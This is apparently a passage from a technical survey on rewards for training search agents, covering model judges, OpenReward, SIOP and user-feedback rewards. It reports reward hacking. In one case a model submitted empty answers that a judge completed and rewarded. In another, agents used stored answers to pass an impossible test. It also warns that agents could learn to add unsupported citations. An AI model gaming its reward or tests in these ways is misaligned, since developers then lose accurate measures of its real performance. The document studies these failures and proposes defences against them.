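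Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme case in *Debate as Reward*. They trained a 14B model to propose research ideas, using a judge that compared each idea with the abstract of a published paper on the same question. The reward was 1 if the methods matched and 0 otherwise. During development, the model learned to submit answers that left out the idea. The judge supplied the missing idea in its own reasoning, found that it matched the abstract, and gave the full reward.

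This judge had a reference, so a reference alone doesn't prevent such failures. String comparison would have given the empty answer 0, because it can't fill in missing content as a model judge can. The same ability lets a model judge recognise a correct idea in unfamiliar words.

Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty versions of the judge's instructions. They tested changes on 177 ideas collected from several training runs, each labelled by a majority vote of seven experts. They measured precision, the share of rewarded ideas that deserved the reward. A single model call reached 0.85, so about one reward in seven was a mistake. The final version, in which two models analyse the idea and respond to each other before a third decides, reached 1.00.

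Using ideas from training runs was a good choice, since those are the kind of answers a judge has to score correctly during training. But the researchers used the same 177 examples to compare many versions of the judge, so the version they chose may have won partly because it suits those examples. The set is also small. Even if the judge had made no mistakes on all 177 ideas, its true error rate could be as high as 1.7%, which is above the 1% at which errors took over in the table. The next agent may also find an error that no earlier agent made.

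Developers can limit the damage by having people read highly rewarded answers during training and by stopping when the reward rises but the score on an independent test doesn't. DeepSeek's late, brief use of preference rewards and DR Tulu's negative criteria serve the same purpose. Wahi suggests planting a few test cases that no agent could pass without cheating. A set of 47 contract tests accidentally included one such case. Agents that had found stored answers in their workspace passed all 47, including the impossible one, while the same agent without access to those files scored 68.1%.

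### Judges that can search

A judge without a search tool can't tell whether an unfamiliar fact is true, so it has to rely on what it remembers or on how convincing the answer sounds. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) address this in *OPENREWARD* with a judge that is a search agent. It reads a request and two long responses, chooses tools to look up evidence, and names the better response.

They trained this judge with GRPO and a verifiable reward, since each training pair has a stored verdict. The reward is

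R = R_verdict + sign(R_verdict) × λ × R_tool

R_verdict is 1 if the judge picks the right response and 0 otherwise. R_tool gives credit for choosing suitable tools, with weight λ. The sign term is 0 after a wrong verdict, so a judge that picks the wrong response gets no reward, even if its searches seem sensible.

The developers produced the stored verdicts without human judges. A language model wrote a question from a document and then answered it twice, once with the document and once without. The developers labelled the answer written with the document as the better one, which gave them more than 27,000 training pairs at little cost.

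The judge was tested on another 2,000 pairs made the same way. Each score is the percentage of a judge's verdicts that match the label. RM-R1 is an earlier 7B judge without tools.

| Judge | Wikipedia | Science | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | 55.4 | 54.8 | 52.3 | 54.2 |
| RM-R1, trained further on the same pairs | 66.0 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with tools | 77.0 | 48.0 | 34.0 | 53.0 |
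| Claude Opus 4.1 with tools | 75.6 | 56.1 | 58.0 | 63.2 |
| OpenReward, 7B | 93.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 91.3 |

Part of OpenReward's very large lead comes from predicting how the developers made the pairs. RM-R1 gained 14 points from the same training pairs, even though it couldn't look anything up. It may have learned to recognize typical features of answers written from a document, such as more specific details.

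On medical questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the labelled answer only 34% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it usually preferred the answer written without the document. It may be a poor judge of medical answers. The answer from a model's general knowledge may also be better in some cases, because a single document can cover a health question narrowly. Having people judge a sample of these pairs would help to test both explanations.

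On two public tests that weren't built this way, PandaLM and RewardBench, OpenReward averaged 78.5%. The best competing 7B judge averaged 78.1% after training on 420,000 pairs, about 15 times as many as OpenReward used. However, RewardBench's responses average only 93 tokens, compared with about 600 in OpenReward's own tests, so its results are weak evidence of how well a judge handles long reports.

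Hu, Shi and colleagues also used OpenReward to choose among finished answers and to select training examples, and report improvements from both. These uses optimize less heavily for the judge's score than thousands of training updates do. Searching also makes each verdict slower. ArenaRL needs 14 comparisons to rank eight rollouts, so a judge that made three searches per comparison would run 42 searches for one request, or 84 if it read each pair in both orders. A judge that searches can also make the same mistakes as a search agent, such as accepting a claim because several pages repeat it.

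### Agreement in place of a judge

Another approach uses agreement among the agent's own answers as the reward. If several rollouts search separately and reach the same answer, it is more likely to be right than an answer that only one of them reached. But their errors aren't independent, because rollouts from one model share its gaps in knowledge and may all retrieve the same misleading page.

*Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, or SIOP, by Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), combines agreement with evidence. For each question, the agent produces several rollouts. A small language model trained to recognise whether one statement implies another puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Obama" and "President Barack Obama" should count as one answer. The same model estimates how strongly the retrieved passages support each group's answer. The group's share is then

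share of c = m(c) × exp(r(c)) / Σ m(c′) × exp(r(c′))

where m(c) is the fraction of rollouts in group c, r(c) is its evidence score between 0 and 1, and the sum covers all the groups.

Suppose eight rollouts answer the question about Sonia Sotomayor. Five say "Bill Clinton", who had earlier nominated her to an appeals court, and three correctly say "Barack Obama". A method that treats the majority answer as correct would give the five wrong rollouts a reward of 1 and the others 0. GRPO would turn these rewards into advantages of about +0.77 and −1.29, making the agent more likely to repeat the error.

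With SIOP, the evidence can overturn the majority vote. Suppose three rollouts correctly answer Obama and five answer Clinton. If the passages support Obama with a score of 0.8 and Clinton with 0.2, the weights are 3 × e^0.8 ≈ 6.7 for Obama and 5 × e^0.2 ≈ 6.1 for Clinton, so the three correct rollouts get 52% of the total weight. To overcome a five-to-three majority, the minority answer's evidence score must exceed the majority answer's by more than ln(5/3), or about 0.51.

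That gap is hard to reach on a two-hop question, because SIOP averages the evidence over every turn of a rollout. The first search only identifies the author of *My Beloved World* and doesn't support any president. Even if the second search supports Obama perfectly, the average is only 0.5. If no passage supports Clinton, the weights are 3 × e^0.5 ≈ 4.95 for Obama and 5 for Clinton, so Clinton still narrowly wins. Doubling the weight on evidence would halve the required gap, but it would also make the reward more sensitive to misleading pages.

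SIOP also rewards individual turns. After each search, it measures how much more probable the rollout's own final answer has become and multiplies that change by the answer's share. At the end, it adds the share itself as a reward. A search that led toward Clinton can therefore earn credit even in a wrong rollout, but it earns less if Clinton's share is small.

The table gives average exact match over the seven test sets that Search-R1 used. The first three methods use no reference answers in training, and the last two do.

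| Source of the reward | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer treated as correct (TTRL) | 0.344 | 0.374 |
| How common the answer is (EMPO) | 0.353 | 0.377 |
| SIOP | 0.360 | 0.388 |
| Reference answer, one score per rollout (GRPO) | 0.371 | 0.388 |
| Reference answer, credit for each turn (IGPO) | 0.369 | 0.401 |

SIOP came close to training with reference answers, and at 8B it matched ordinary GRPO. Without the evidence scores, the 4B model's score fell to 0.347, so weighing the evidence seems worthwhile. But SIOP's advantage over simpler agreement-based rewards is small and uneven. At 4B, it scored 0.367 to EMPO's 0.301 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but 0.408 to EMPO's 0.456 on Bamboogle. The comparison also leaves out the untrained models, so it doesn't show how much any of the methods improved them.

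All these questions have short, known answers, which made it possible to test SIOP, but developers could also have used ordinary verifiable rewards for them. The method is more useful for questions with a short answer that nobody has recorded, such as how many supplier contracts renew before June. It is less useful for reports. Eight reports on the battery market would almost never fully imply one another, so each would form its own group, and agreement would add nothing to the reward.

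### When users supply the reward

User votes, unlike rewards from a judge or a group of rollouts, come from people who know what they wanted. But users often ask because they don't know the answer, so they may be bad at telling whether a response is correct. In Search Arena, which collected about 12,000 votes, Miroyan and colleagues found that the number of citations and the kinds of sources influenced which response people preferred. An agent trained on such votes could learn to add citations whether or not they support its claims.

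Even if the reward includes a score for correctness, a wrong answer can earn more than a correct one. Suppose correctness counts for 30% of the reward and a prediction of the user's preference for 70%. A correct but blunt answer with a preference score of 0.3 earns 0.51, while a charming wrong answer with a preference score of 0.9 earns 0.63.

A gate prevents that by letting preference count only after an answer has passed a check, for example with

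reward = correct × (1 + 0.5 × preference)

where correct is 1 or 0. The blunt answer now earns 1.15 and the charming one earns 0. However pleasing a wrong answer is, it can't beat a correct one. OpenReward uses the same idea when it withholds credit for searches after a wrong verdict. Wahi's system also has a gate, in which fixed checks can reject a change that the model judge has approved, but the judge can't overrule the checks. In about fifty rounds of optimization, the gates stopped or reversed 13 changes, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

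The gate is only as reliable as the check it uses. For the trip to Lisbon, it could require that the plan stays within €600 and that the museums are open, and leave the rest to the preference reward. When every rollout passes, the preference reward alone determines the advantages, so even a slight bias toward longer answers could train the agent to write longer ones.

Clicks measure whether a link looked worth opening, and ratings measure whether the user was pleased at the time. Someone given the wrong departure time for a flight could rate the answer highly and discover the mistake at the airport. People who rate answers may also differ from those who don't. If a user doesn't search again, the answer may have been good, or the user may have believed a wrong one or given up.

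User feedback is also hard to use with GRPO, which needs scores for perhaps eight or sixteen answers to the same request, while a user normally sees only one. Developers can train a reward model on past feedback to predict the missing scores, but that model is again a learned judge with weaknesses that training can exploit.

User behaviour is more useful for testing a finished agent than for training one, because the finished agent hasn't been trained against those users' reactions. In an A/B test, a company can count how often people return to the same question or complain later. The most informative signals are later outcomes, such as whether a corrected script keeps running or a traveller has to change a booking. These take longer to collect than clicks, and only some requests produce them.
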